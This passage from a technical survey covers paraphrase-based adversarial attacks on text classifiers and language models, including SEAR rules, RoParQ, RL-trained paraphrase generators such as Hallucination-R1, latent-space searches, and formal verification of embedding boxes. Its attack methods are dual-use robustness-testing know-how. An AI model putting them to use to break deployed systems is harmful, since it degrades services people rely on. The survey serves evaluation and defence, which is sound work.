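On sentiment, retraining on controlled paraphrases reduced failures more than retraining on back-translations, which barely reduced them and lowered test accuracy. Iyyer and colleagues caution that they measured robustness only to the templates used in training. Even against paraphrases from those templates, the retrained sentiment classifier failed on 31.4% of sentences.

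### From single failures to rules

In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) turn individual failures into general replacement rules, because a developer can't tell what to fix from a list of several hundred broken sentences. They also start from back-translation, using Portuguese and French as intermediate languages. They combine the translation systems' probabilities to get P(x′|x), the probability that back-translating x produces x′.

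This probability is a poor measure of paraphrase quality because all the possible outputs share it. Suppose one sentence has nine perfect paraphrases and another has one, and that the system is just as likely to return an exact copy as any of them. Each output for the first sentence then has probability 0.1, and each output for the second has probability 0.5, though all the paraphrases are equally good. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of an exact copy:

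S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

In the example, every paraphrase now scores 1. A paraphrase x′ counts as equivalent to x if S is at least 0.0008, a threshold chosen to agree with the judgments of paid raters. This threshold is permissive, since it accepts a paraphrase that the system is 1,250 times less likely to produce than a copy of x. The search works through the paraphrases until one changes the model's answer or the score drops below the threshold.

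If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" produces a failure, the method proposes a rule that replaces "What" with "Which" everywhere. It also proposes narrower rules, such as making the replacement only before "color" or only before a noun. It then discards any rule if fewer than 90% of the rewritten sentences count as equivalent. The unrestricted rule fails this test because it produces sentences like "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, a greedy algorithm chooses a limited number that cause many high-scoring failures without covering the same inputs twice. The algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total score. Finally, a person decides which rules to keep.

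The surviving rules were simple. Adding a second question mark made a reading-comprehension model fail on 3% of the questions it had answered correctly. For a model that answers questions about pictures, replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun changed 3.9% of correct answers, and spelling "color" as "colour" changed 2.2%. No training question began with "Which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the "colour" failures occurred because the training questions mostly used American spelling. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a Stanford reading group's post about the paper, points out that such percentages depend on how often a rule applies, so the spelling rule would work every time if only 2.2% of the questions contained "color".

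Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules and then to review 20 generated ones for each task. On average, they accepted 17.3 of the 20 rules for sentiment but only 8.7 for questions about pictures, where they rejected one that produces "Where is the water bottles". The accepted rules changed 14.2% of correct answers about pictures and 10.9% of correct sentiment labels. The rules people wrote themselves changed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively, and took longer to write than the generated ones took to review.

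Most reviewers also accepted a sentiment rule that changes "is" to "was". "Ray Charles was legendary" isn't quite equivalent to "Ray Charles is legendary", though it is just as favourable. Nie reports a similar objection from the reading group and notes that "equivalent" in this work means whatever the raters accepted.

For each task, they then took the rules that at least 20 people had accepted, applied them to the training data, and retrained the model. The failure rate on inputs rewritten by these rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment analysis, with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. This suggests that the method is useful for fixing known bugs, but it doesn't measure how the models handle other rewordings.

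### Paraphrases written by large language models

Both generators from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. The translation-based one was inaccurate on long texts and stayed close to the original's structure, while the syntactic one needed a parser and a fixed set of templates. A large language model can produce such paraphrases from a one-paragraph instruction.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, had two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each rewrite 31,610 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. The models also received the answer options and the correct answer, to keep the rewrites faithful to the question. A third model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered the original and both rewrites with the options in eight different orders. Choi calls it "perfectly correct" on a wording if it chose the right answer in all eight orders, so a single error makes a wording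 count as a failure. Choi kept the 10,274 questions, about a third, on which Llama was perfectly correct for one or two of the three wordings.

The benchmark measures consistency rather than attack success. For each question, it calculates the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings. The score is −log₂ of the average deviation over all questions, so higher scores mean more consistent answers. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19, which corresponds to an average deviation of 0.22, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43, or 0.09. Larger models in the same family generally scored higher. The comparison is unfair to Llama-3.1-8B, however, because Choi selected questions that this model answered inconsistently.

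A model can also be consistent but wrong. Mistral-7B answered only 34.4% of the mathematical questions correctly but scored 2.73 on them, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 73.8% correctly and scored 1.92. The score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Choi also fine-tuned three small models to restate each question and check their answer against a paraphrase. Consistency improved in five of six comparisons, including a rise from 2.19 to 2.63 for Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge. It fell for Mistral-7B on mathematics, where Llama-3.1-8B also lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy. Only the fine-tuned models received a prompt asking for the paraphrase at test time, so some of the gain may come from the prompt.

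### Generators trained to cause failures

These methods generate paraphrases and then test them, without using the results to improve the generator. Iyyer and colleagues had suggested feeding the classifier's responses back into the generator. Vijayaraghavan and Roy did something similar in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019). They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, to attack classifiers of film reviews and news articles.

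The easiest way to change a classifier's label is to change the text's meaning, so the generator's reward has to discourage this. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a paraphrase model with a reward designed to favour valid adversarial examples, and reports more successful attacks than the same model produced before fine-tuning. The reward in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) increases as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The reward also uses an entailment model to check that the original and the paraphrase imply each other. The method penalises the generator for moving too far from the model it started as, which helps keep the text readable.

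The most recent generator of this kind targets models that write their own answers. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, in two stages to rephrase factual questions. In both stages, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, checks whether each paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, and a paraphrase that fails gets no reward.

In the first stage, a paraphrase that passes gets 1 point plus up to 1 more for differing from the other paraphrases of the same question. Without this bonus, the generator could earn its reward by copying the original almost word for word. In the second stage, a question-answering model (another copy of Qwen2.5-3B) answers the paraphrase. If the answer is right, the reward is 0. If it is wrong, the generator receives its first-stage reward plus 1 or 2 points, depending on how wrong the answer is. Training uses about 7,000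 questions that the answering model got right in their original wording, so a wrong answer suggests that the paraphrase caused the error, rather than missing knowledge. The answering model doesn't sample its output at random, so sampling can't explain a changed answer.

The table gives the percentage of questions, among those each model originally answered correctly, on which the model failed when given one paraphrase and when given five, where failing on any of the five counts. A failure counts only if the judge considered the paraphrase equivalent to the original question. The generator's training data included SimpleQuestions but not the other two question sets.

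| Model under test | SimpleQuestions, 1 / 5 | PopQA, 1 / 5 | TruthfulQA, 1 / 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.12 / 86.70 | 37.60 / 82.20 | 47.97 / 86.99 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 34.83 / 71.11 | 36.53 / 80.89 | 55.06 / 87.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.76 / 51.36 | 46.34 / 60.78 | 41.69 / 54.22 |
| GPT-5 | 9.91 / 26.04 | 8.34 / 17.62 | 6.20 / 14.57 |

The attacks transfer well to models that were not used in training. Even GPT-5, by far the most robust model tested, fails on a good share of questions within five attempts. Training also made the generator more effective. On TruthfulQA, single paraphrases by Qwen2.5-3B caused LLaMA-3.1-8B to fail on 34.01% of questions before training and 55.06% after both training stages.

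Still, a much larger model without this training did about as well. Paraphrases from a prompted DeepSeek-V3 made Qwen2.5-7B fail on 50.77% of the same questions with one attempt and 84.52% with five. The trained generator's rates were 45.51% and 85.76%, so the training seems mainly to give a small model an ability that large ones already have.

The exact failure rates warrant caution. DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalence both in training and in the main evaluation, so the generator may have learned to produce paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts. Yu and colleagues checked this with other judges and with people. Human annotators considered 83% of a random sample of paraphrases equivalent, against 87.46% for DeepSeek-V3 on the full set. But this sample included paraphrases that caused no failure, and a search for failures tends to select paraphrases that changed the meaning. The prompt also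 suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. A wrong answer to a question phrased this way is still a failure, though ordinary users might rarely cause it.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the generated paraphrases. They then gave it eight new paraphrases of each question and counted the question as correct only if the model answered every equivalent paraphrase correctly. On SimpleQuestions, accuracy by this measure rose from 6.08% to 16.93% on paraphrases from the trained generator, and from 5.72% to 18.33% on paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3. The second result is more useful because the model hadn't trained on that generator's wording. Yu and colleagues describe their method as a research tool and say it isn't a standalone way to certify a model.

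### What a failed search leaves open

A search tests only the paraphrases it produces. Suppose a generator draws paraphrases independently at random, and the classifier fails on each with probability q. The chance that n draws contain no failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A classifier that fails on a tenth of the generator's paraphrases therefore has a 59% chance of passing a test with five.

More samples give a tighter limit on q. If 300 independent paraphrases produce no failure, q is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies to a random output of the generator, but an attacker chooses the wording. If a generator can produce a million equally likely paraphrases and 1,000 of them cause failures, 300 samples will miss all 1,000 about 74% of the time. The limit on q also doesn't hold for the ten most probable back-translations that Iyyer and colleagues used as a baseline, because those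 aren't random draws.

GPT-5's results on SimpleQuestions show that passing a few paraphrases can be weak evidence of robustness. Of every 100 questions, about 90 survive one paraphrase, but roughly 16 of those 90 fail on one of the next four. If every question had the same 9.91% chance of failure per paraphrase, about 41% would fail within five attempts. The actual figure is 26.04%, so the failures are concentrated in certain questions, and some of the others are probably stable.

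A different search method can also find failures that the first would miss however many samples it took. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their automatic search with people who each had ten attempts to change a model's answer without changing the meaning. The search and the people each succeeded on about a third of the picture questions and a quarter of the sentiment examples, but in about a third of all comparisons, only one of the two found a valid failure. The automatic changes averaged 6 characters for picture questions and 9 for sentiment, while people changed 18 and 43 characters and often restructured the sentence. For example, "Where is the blue van?" became "What is the blue van's location?", a kind of change that the translation-based method rarely produces.

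If we define S(x) as the ten paraphrases already generated, testing all ten is a complete proof of robustness, but only for those ten sentences. Jia and colleagues enclosed the permitted substitutes for each word in a box. That method doesn't extend to everything a paraphrase generator could write, because the generator's word choices at different positions depend on one another.

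## Searching the latent space of text generators

If a generator produces each sentence from a latent vector, an attacker can search over these vectors instead of sampling paraphrases one by one. The attacker finds the original sentence's vector, moves a short distance to another, decodes it, and checks whether the classifier's prediction has changed. This works only if nearby vectors decode to sentences with similar meanings. Wong and Kolter make a similar assumption about images when they define a ball in latent space, but they train on pairs of equivalent images. The text generators below are mostly trained on single sentences, with nothing to show which sentences are equivalent.

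### Finding the nearest code that changes the answer

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) applied this search to images and text in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They argued that a deployed classifier is unlikely to encounter the computed noise in the usual adversarial examples, so they looked for inputs that resemble ordinary data but still make the classifier fail.

Their method needs a generator G, which turns a code z into an input, and an inverter I, which turns an input x into a code. They first train G as a generative adversarial network, with codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. Such a network has no encoder, so they train I separately. Its loss penalises the difference between x and G(I(x)), and also the difference between a random code z and I(G(z)). For a classifier f, the natural adversarial example is

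x* = G(z*), where z* minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ over all codes z with f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search uses only the classifier's answers, so it also works on models without gradients.

Zhao and colleagues give two ways to search for z*. The simpler one draws N random codes from a thin shell around I(x), at distances between r and r + Δr. If any of them change the classifier's prediction, it returns the closest one that does. Otherwise, it moves out to the next shell. For text, N is 100 and Δr is 0.01, so reaching a distance of 0.26 takes about 2,600 queries.

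The faster method starts with a wide range of distances, from 0 to some r. If a sample changes the answer, r shrinks to the distance of the closest such sample. If none does, the method samples only the outer half of the range, which it can cover more densely. Once the range is narrower than Δr, the method works inwards from r one shell at a time and stops after a fixed number of consecutive shells in which no sample changes the answer. It was about four times as fast and gave similar results. Both methods yield only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial code, because 100 samples cover very little of a shell in 100 dimensions.

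Generative adversarial networks are hard to train on sentences because choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient. Zhao and colleagues therefore use an existing model, the adversarially regularised autoencoder. Its encoder turns a sentence into 300 numbers, and its decoder, a recurrent network, turns these back into words. A separate generator turns a random z of 100 numbers into 300, and a discriminator compares the results with the encoder's vectors. Training adjusts the encoder and the generator until the two kinds of vector are hard to tell apart, so the adversarial part of the training uses only these vectors, not words. The inverter maps the 300 numbers back to 100. The training sentences had at most 10 words and came from a public collection of English sentence pairs labelled for entailment.

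### Entailment and translation

The entailment classifiers here decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Zhao and colleagues kept the premise fixed and searched for a new hypothesis. They compared three classifiers on 1,260 test sentences. The last column shows how often each classifier needed the largest distance of the three.

| Classifier | Test accuracy | Average distance | Largest distance |
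|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Recurrent network | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Tree-structured recurrent network | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

More accurate classifiers changed their answers only at longer distances in the latent space, and 80 classifiers of handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues conclude that this distance can help evaluate classifiers without labelled data.

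They also ran a small pilot study with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question. When the target was the plain recurrent network, participants judged 86% of the altered hypotheses grammatical and 81% similar to the original. For the tree-structured network, the figures were 78% and 58%. Participants were not asked whether the correct label had changed.

In one published example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is neutral. Against the tree-structured network, the search found the hypothesis "The man is lost in a bed", which the network labelled a contradiction. That seems right, since a man walking among trees is not in a bed. The word-vector classifier wrongly labelled the original pair a contradiction, then switched to the correct label when the hypothesis became "The man is lost at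 the woods". The search counts both cases as adversarial examples because it checks only whether the classifier's answer changed, not whether either answer is correct.

The distance therefore measures how far the search moved in one generator's latent space before the classifier changed its answer, whether or not that change was correct. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything would have an unlimited distance and poor accuracy. Among sensibly trained classifiers, a larger distance may well indicate fewer mistakes near the original. But the further the search goes, the more likely the correct answer is to have changed too, which is consistent with the drop in perceived similarity from 81% to 58%.

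The distances are also small for this space, where two random codes of 100 normally distributed numbers are about 14 apart. Even 0.26 is less than 2% of that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class, and note that attacks on pixels assume the same. But a sentence, unlike an image, has to change by at least a word or a punctuation mark. Their samples near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" include "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant".

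The translation experiment depends much less on whether the meaning stays the same. Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences with two verbs that Google Translate, as of October 2017, translated into German with only one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", they found "People sitting in a living room eating". The German translation of the second sentence combined "living room" and "eating" into a single noun, so the people were no longer eating. The change of setting doesn't matter here, because one can check the new sentence against its own translation. They also searched for sentences whose translation contained "stehen" (stand), which changed "sitting on the sidewalk" to "stand on the bench". The translation of the new sentence was correct, and they suggest using such results for language learning.

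### Attacks that keep less of the original

When the output can't be reliably kept close to an original text, an alternative is to generate text without one. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) train a variational autoencoder to write film reviews with a requested sentiment. An additional loss rewards reviews that a target classifier assigns to the opposite class. After training, they draw a random latent code, choose a positive or negative sentiment, and decode a review.

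The generator can easily satisfy the additional loss by producing a negative review when it should produce a positive one. Ren and colleagues therefore add a discriminator for each class, trained with real reviews of that class. On short reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, the attack succeeded 94.1% of the time without the discriminators, but only 15% of a manually checked sample was valid. Adding them lowered the success rate slightly, to 90.2%, but raised validity to 75%. Results on longer reviews were similar.

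These reviews can reveal a classifier's mistakes, but they can't show whether it answers consistently when someone rewords a given review, because there is no original review x and hence no S(x). The same model can also encode a real review and decode an altered one. In one example, "read the novel" became "love the book". Ren and colleagues consider this a sensible substitution, but reading a novel doesn't imply loving it.

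In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) add a sentence to the original text without changing the rest. Their autoencoder follows the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The encoder combines codes from the leaves up to the root, and the decoder writes words down the same tree from the root, which helps preserve the syntax. They then use gradient descent to search for a small change to the root code or to the individual word codes that makes the target model give a chosen wrong answer.

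In one example, a passage says that Jonathan Powell suspended production of a television series in 1989, and the question is who ended it. The attack changes the false statement "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989" to "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988". When this sentence is added to the passage, a question-answering model answers "Donald Trump". Here the change in meaning is necessary because the original statement would contradict the passage. The method discards any added sentence that shares words with the sentence containing the answer.

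Changing the word codes cut BERT's accuracy on restaurant and shop reviews to 0.7%, while changing the root code cut it to 36.3%. People preferred the language of the root version by about two to one. Their accuracy at judging the reviews' sentiment fell from 95% to 82% with either version. This drop of 13 percentage points suggests that some added sentences made the sentiment less clear, although Wang and colleagues describe people as barely affected.

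A third approach changes one chosen property of the text. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) splits the decoder's input into a code for the sentence and a code for an attribute that should not affect the label, such as the product category of an Amazon review. The attack keeps the sentence code, tries every other category, and picks the one that most increases the sentiment classifier's loss. In one example, a positive review of an "amazing knife" becomes one of an "amazing case", and the classifier labels it negative. But the attack also changes "only switched because i got tired of the same old knife" to "only problem because i got tired of the same old kindle", which adds a complaint. The paper assumes that the label stays the same and reports no human check of this. Even if the label did stay the same, the two texts would have the same sentiment but different meanings.

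*CAT-Gen* also gives examples of how Zhao and colleagues' method changes entailment sentences. In one, "Two friends waiting for a family together" became "the two workers are married".

### When the decoder ignores the code

Besides producing very different outputs from nearby codes, a decoder can ignore the code altogether. This is posterior collapse, which Ren and colleagues call KL-vanishing. During training, an autoregressive decoder receives the correct previous words as well as the code, and it can often predict the next word from those words alone. The divergence term in a variational autoencoder's loss also penalises codes that carry information about the sentence. The easiest way to lower the loss is then for the encoder to return nearly the same distribution for every sentence and for the decoder to act as an ordinary language model.

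Ren and colleagues use two common remedies. They gradually raise the weight of the divergence term from 0 to 1, so the decoder learns to use the code before the penalty takes full effect. They also randomly hide some of the previous words from the decoder. They do not report how much information the code carries afterwards, although the divergence would be one measure of this.

Collapse could make a classifier look robust. If every code gives the same sentence, a search in the style of Zhao and colleagues will move outwards indefinitely without changing the classifier's answer. Counting the distinct sentences that the search has decoded would expose this. (Zhao and colleagues' own autoencoder has no divergence term of this kind, and its samples do vary with the code.)

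### Gaps between the codes of real texts

During training, an autoencoder's decoder sees only a finite number of codes. Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) observe in *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling* that the encoder maps no text to broad regions of the latent space, and nothing directly determines what the decoder writes there. Such regions can exist even when reconstruction is perfect. Their plain autoencoder compresses 512 tokens into 16 vectors and recovers every token, but they found that training for reconstruction alone produces a brittle latent space.

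They needed a better latent space for text diffusion, in which a model turns random noise into a latent code over many small steps and a decoder then writes all the words in parallel. This decoder has no previous words to rely on, so it has to use the code, which removes the usual cause of posterior collapse. To make the space smoother, they corrupt the encoder's features and the latent code during training and require the autoencoder to recover the clean version.

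To test smoothness, they mixed the codes of two random texts, passed the mixture through the diffusion model, decoded it and measured perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns the words higher probability, so low perplexity roughly indicates fluent text. Perplexity rose for both autoencoders as the mixture approached equal parts, but much faster for the plain one. The improved decoder also recovered the original text almost perfectly after they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the text's code.

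If almost every random step from a sentence's code decodes to the same sentence, the latent space is useful for generating text but less useful for defining a perturbation set, because the neighbourhood contains few paraphrases. An attacker who chooses the direction of the step might still find a different text, and testing with random noise doesn't measure that.

Meshchaninov and colleagues also took codes produced by the diffusion model, decoded them to text and encoded the text again. The mean squared difference between the two codes fell from 0.721 for the plain autoencoder to 0.499 with all their changes. This is still large, since they scale each coordinate to a variance of 1 and unrelated codes would differ by about 2. Distance is therefore ambiguous in a latent search, because z* may be close to the original's code while the text it decodes to is encoded further away. The original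 has the same problem if G(I(x)) differs from x, because the sentence has then changed before the search starts.

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) trains the latent space and the diffusion model together and adds noise to the decoder's input. It tests smoothness by decoding the average of two random codes and measuring the perplexity of the resulting text. This text was poor with little noise and improved with moderate noise. At the highest noise level, generated text had low perplexity but had lost most of its variety, so low perplexity alone doesn't show that a space is good. At the chosen setting, the jointly trained space was the smoothest of those compared, including one built in the style of Meshchaninov and colleagues.

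These newer spaces seem to have fewer places where the decoder writes nonsense. But both interpolation tests measure fluency, so a space could pass them even if it placed a sentence next to its negation, since the two can be equally fluent.

### Neighbours with opposite meanings

*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) directly tests whether sentence vectors represent meaning, using models that turn sentences into vectors but do not decode them. It compares each original sentence with a negated version and a lightly garbled one. If the vectors represent meaning, the original should be closer to the garbled version than to the negated one. This was mostly true for GroNLP, though the two groups overlapped. For FastText, an older method based on word vectors, the negated sentences were closer. Any ball around a FastText vector large enough to include the typical garbled sentence will therefore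 tend to include the negation too. The test also separated the two groups less well as sentences got longer.

It would be useful to know the same about SONAR, probably the most convenient sentence autoencoder for a latent search. *SONAR* (2023) has an encoder that maps sentences in many languages to a shared space of 1,024-number vectors, and a decoder that turns those vectors back into text. Researchers have since built other systems on it, such as *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to predict the vector of the next sentence. *SONAR-LLM* scores each prediction by the probability that SONAR's decoder gives to the correct words, whereas an earlier model could use squared distance from the correct vector. Scoring by probability avoids the assumption that nearby vectors have nearly the same meaning.

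There is little direct evidence about SONAR's neighbourhoods. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) adds Gaussian noise of length about 0.03 to the difference between two sentence vectors and decodes the results. It calls this a quick sanity check, and tests only ten perturbations of one pair of sentences. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which decodes language from recordings of brain activity, compares SONAR with other sentence spaces. Because its vectors are noisy predictions, it treats recovering a sentence from an imprecise vector as a separate requirement from recovering it from an exact one. But recovering the original sentence from a noisy vector is different from having paraphrases nearby.

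*Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) gives some indication of which content is most fragile. It adds noise to the sentence vectors that a model uses as intermediate steps when solving problems. Performance fell fastest on arithmetic word problems, where a single wrong number can spoil the answer. Decoding each vector to text and encoding it again made the model more robust than passing the noisy vector straight to the next step. A latent search could likewise re-encode each candidate sentence and measure distance from the new vector, although a fluent sentence with the wrong number might still fall within the allowed distance.

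## Verifying regions of embedding space built from paraphrases

A latent search needs a decoder because an attack on a text classifier has to end in a text. Casadio and colleagues can verify a whole region of vectors without decoding them, because the classifier receives only a sentence's vector. Their proofs involve no sampling and cover every point in the region, including the vectors of sentences that nobody has written yet.

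### From a sentence to a verified box

The method starts with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program makes six word-level variants: it deletes a word, repeats one, reorders words, negates the verb, changes its number and changes its tense. An encoder then turns the original and the six variants into vectors v₀, …, v₆. The embedding region is the smallest box that contains all seven:

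B = {x : minᵢ vᵢⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ vᵢⱼ for every coordinate j}.

The vectors have 30 coordinates, and a new sentence belongs to the region if each coordinate of its vector falls within the range set for that coordinate. "Am I speaking with a person?" could belong to the region even if it shares few words with the original sentence.

Variants can also come from typos or from models that rephrase whole sentences, such as Vicuna and Polyjuice. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, is an odd choice because its developers built it to write counterfactuals, altered texts that show how a model's answer responds to a change. These texts often change the original's meaning on purpose, so a box around them is a sound specification only if they still belong to the original's class.

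A box also contains many points that lie far from all the vectors used to build it. The convex hull, the smallest region that contains the vectors and everything between them, would fit more closely. But the computation required to find it for p points in m dimensions grows as p^(m/2), which is about 5 trillion for seven points in 30 dimensions. Casadio and colleagues keep the box but first rotate the data so that the directions in which the vectors vary most line up with the axes. In two dimensions, for example, the smallest upright box around (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) is a square of area 4. Rotating the points by 45 degrees puts them on one axis, which shrinks the box to a line segment.

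Next comes adversarial training on the boxes. Starting from a point x in a box, an attack repeats the step

x ← proj_B(x + γ · sign(∇ℓ)),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, γ holds a step size for each coordinate, and proj_B moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. The step sizes differ because a box can be much wider in one direction than in another.

Finally, a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The classifier has about 4,200 parameters, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs.

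The proof covers only this small network. The smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues use has 22 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many. They have to trust it to place sentences with the same meaning close together, and trust the generator to keep the meaning of the original. Extending the proof to the encoder seems a long way off, because these encoders are transformers, which are hard to verify. The two image transformers that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* have fewer than 80,000 parameters, because the team that proposed them kept them shallow and narrow to allow for this difficulty. A proof through a text encoder would also have to start from a set of texts, which is what the box replaces.

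### Proving more and covering more

Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Making the regions smaller raises it, so Casadio and colleagues also measure what the regions contain. Generalisability is the share of a set V of sentence vectors that fall in at least one of the regions S₁, …, S_l:

G = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|.

Here V holds the vectors of newly generated variants of the dataset's sentences.

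They use two datasets. One has 6,800 English queries, half of which call for a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine. This half includes 680 ambiguous queries, added as a precaution. The other has 2,917 queries, just under half of them medical questions that a chatbot might have to avoid answering. For both datasets, the regions surround only sentences that the classifier is supposed to detect.

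The table compares the boxes with cubes that extend a distance ε from a sentence's vector along every axis. Building a cube requires no variants. "After" means after adversarial training on the same kind of region. Marabou verified the larger cubes and the boxes around variants, and ERAN verified the others. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Regions | New variants inside | Verified before | Verified after |
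|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.95 | 88.67 | 98.22 |
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 38.47 | 1.79 | 18.46 |
| Robot questions | Boxes around word-level variants | 47.67 | 11.69 | 45.12 |
| Robot questions | One box for the whole class | 50.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.09 | 97.86 | 99.60 |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 28.49 | 37.96 | 62.57 |
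| Medical queries | Boxes around Polyjuice variants | 28.74 | 61.57 | 82.24 |
| Medical queries | One box for the whole class | 37.13 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless, since they contain almost no sentences besides the one at the centre. A single box for the whole class covers the most variants but can't be verified at all, even after being cut down to exclude sentences of the other class.

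The boxes around variants are the best compromise. On robot questions, they have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more of the new variants, and after training the verifier proves more than twice as many of the boxes as of the cubes. On medical queries, the coverage is almost the same, but the boxes are much easier to verify. Their average volume there is 200 times that of the cubes, though in 30 dimensions this requires sides only about 19% longer. Training on the boxes lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset.

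Adding the variants to the training data doesn't have this effect. It left the verified share of the robot boxes at 11.30% and lowered that of the medical boxes to 38.22%. This is not very surprising, since a classifier can get every variant right and still fail somewhere between them. How much the exact shape of the training region matters is less clear. A classifier trained on the larger cubes was verified on 41.93% of the word-level robot boxes, almost as many as one trained on those boxes. The difference was larger on the Polyjuice boxes, at 66.22% against 82.24%.

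Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that boxes covering so little of the space contain nearly half of the new variants of robot questions. Together, the word-level boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the region that encloses the dataset. But this fraction makes the boxes seem smaller than they are, because in 30 dimensions a box of average volume can have sides about a seventh as long as those of the enclosing region.

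The 47.67% figure has two more serious limitations. It includes variants in all the boxes, although the verifier could prove fewer than half of those boxes. Also, the new variants of robot questions contained only typos and word-level changes. The medical variants did include rephrased sentences, but these came from Polyjuice, which had also supplied the boxes.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues used Vicuna's rephrasings together with typos and word-level changes, and counted only variants in verified boxes. They also tried dropping any variant whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it is 1 if they point the same way. All figures are percentages, obtained with the Marabou verifier and the 22-million-parameter encoder.

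| Dataset | Training | Boxes verified | Variants in verified boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Ordinary | 2.56 | 2.85 |
| Robot questions | On the boxes | 15.92 | 19.00 |
| Robot questions | On boxes around filtered variants | 21.89 | 21.65 |
| Medical queries | Ordinary | 58.71 | 58.82 |
| Medical queries | On the boxes | 70.61 | 70.05 |
| Medical queries | On boxes around filtered variants | 73.47 | 70.60 |

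The last two columns are nearly equal in every row, probably because Casadio and colleagues counted the same variants that they used to build the boxes. Each box contains its own variants by construction, so if 70% of the boxes pass, about 70% of the variants lie in verified boxes. The last column is therefore weak evidence about wordings that weren't used to build the boxes.

Filtering helped verification, presumably because removing outlying vectors shrank the boxes. For robot questions, it removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings. However, the filter relies on the same encoder as the boxes, so it can't remove a bad rephrasing that the encoder wrongly places near the original. Larger encoders gave larger boxes and fewer proofs. With encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, 11–12% of the robot boxes and 20–25% of the medical boxes passed after training.

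### How much depends on the verifier

A proof may fail because of a weakness in the verifier rather than in the classifier. Casadio and colleagues ran several verifiers on the same medical classifier, trained on Polyjuice boxes. CORA, which computes an outer limit on the network's possible outputs, verified 29.10% of the boxes. ERAN works on similar principles but verified 57.36%. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 82.24%, and α,β-CROWN verified 88.41%.

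(An earlier passage in the paper ranks Marabou above α,β-CROWN, which this comparison contradicts.)

The classifier was the same each time, so at least 88.41% of the boxes have the property, and CORA failed to verify most of these. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are complete, meaning they would eventually decide every case, so the difference between them probably comes from time limits. CORA verified more regions (55.73%) when it used zonotopes, which can have slanted sides and so fit the vectors more closely than boxes do. The complete verifiers don't accept zonotopes in practice, but Casadio and colleagues expect that they would verify more regions if they did.

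In 2024, Casadio and colleagues turned their method into safeNLP, the first language benchmark in the annual verification competition. It contains one trained classifier for each dataset and 1,080 randomly chosen boxes, built from typos, word-level changes and Vicuna's rephrasings. A tool has 20 seconds per box to decide whether the classifier labels every point in it positive. These limits add up to six hours, the most the rules allow for one benchmark.

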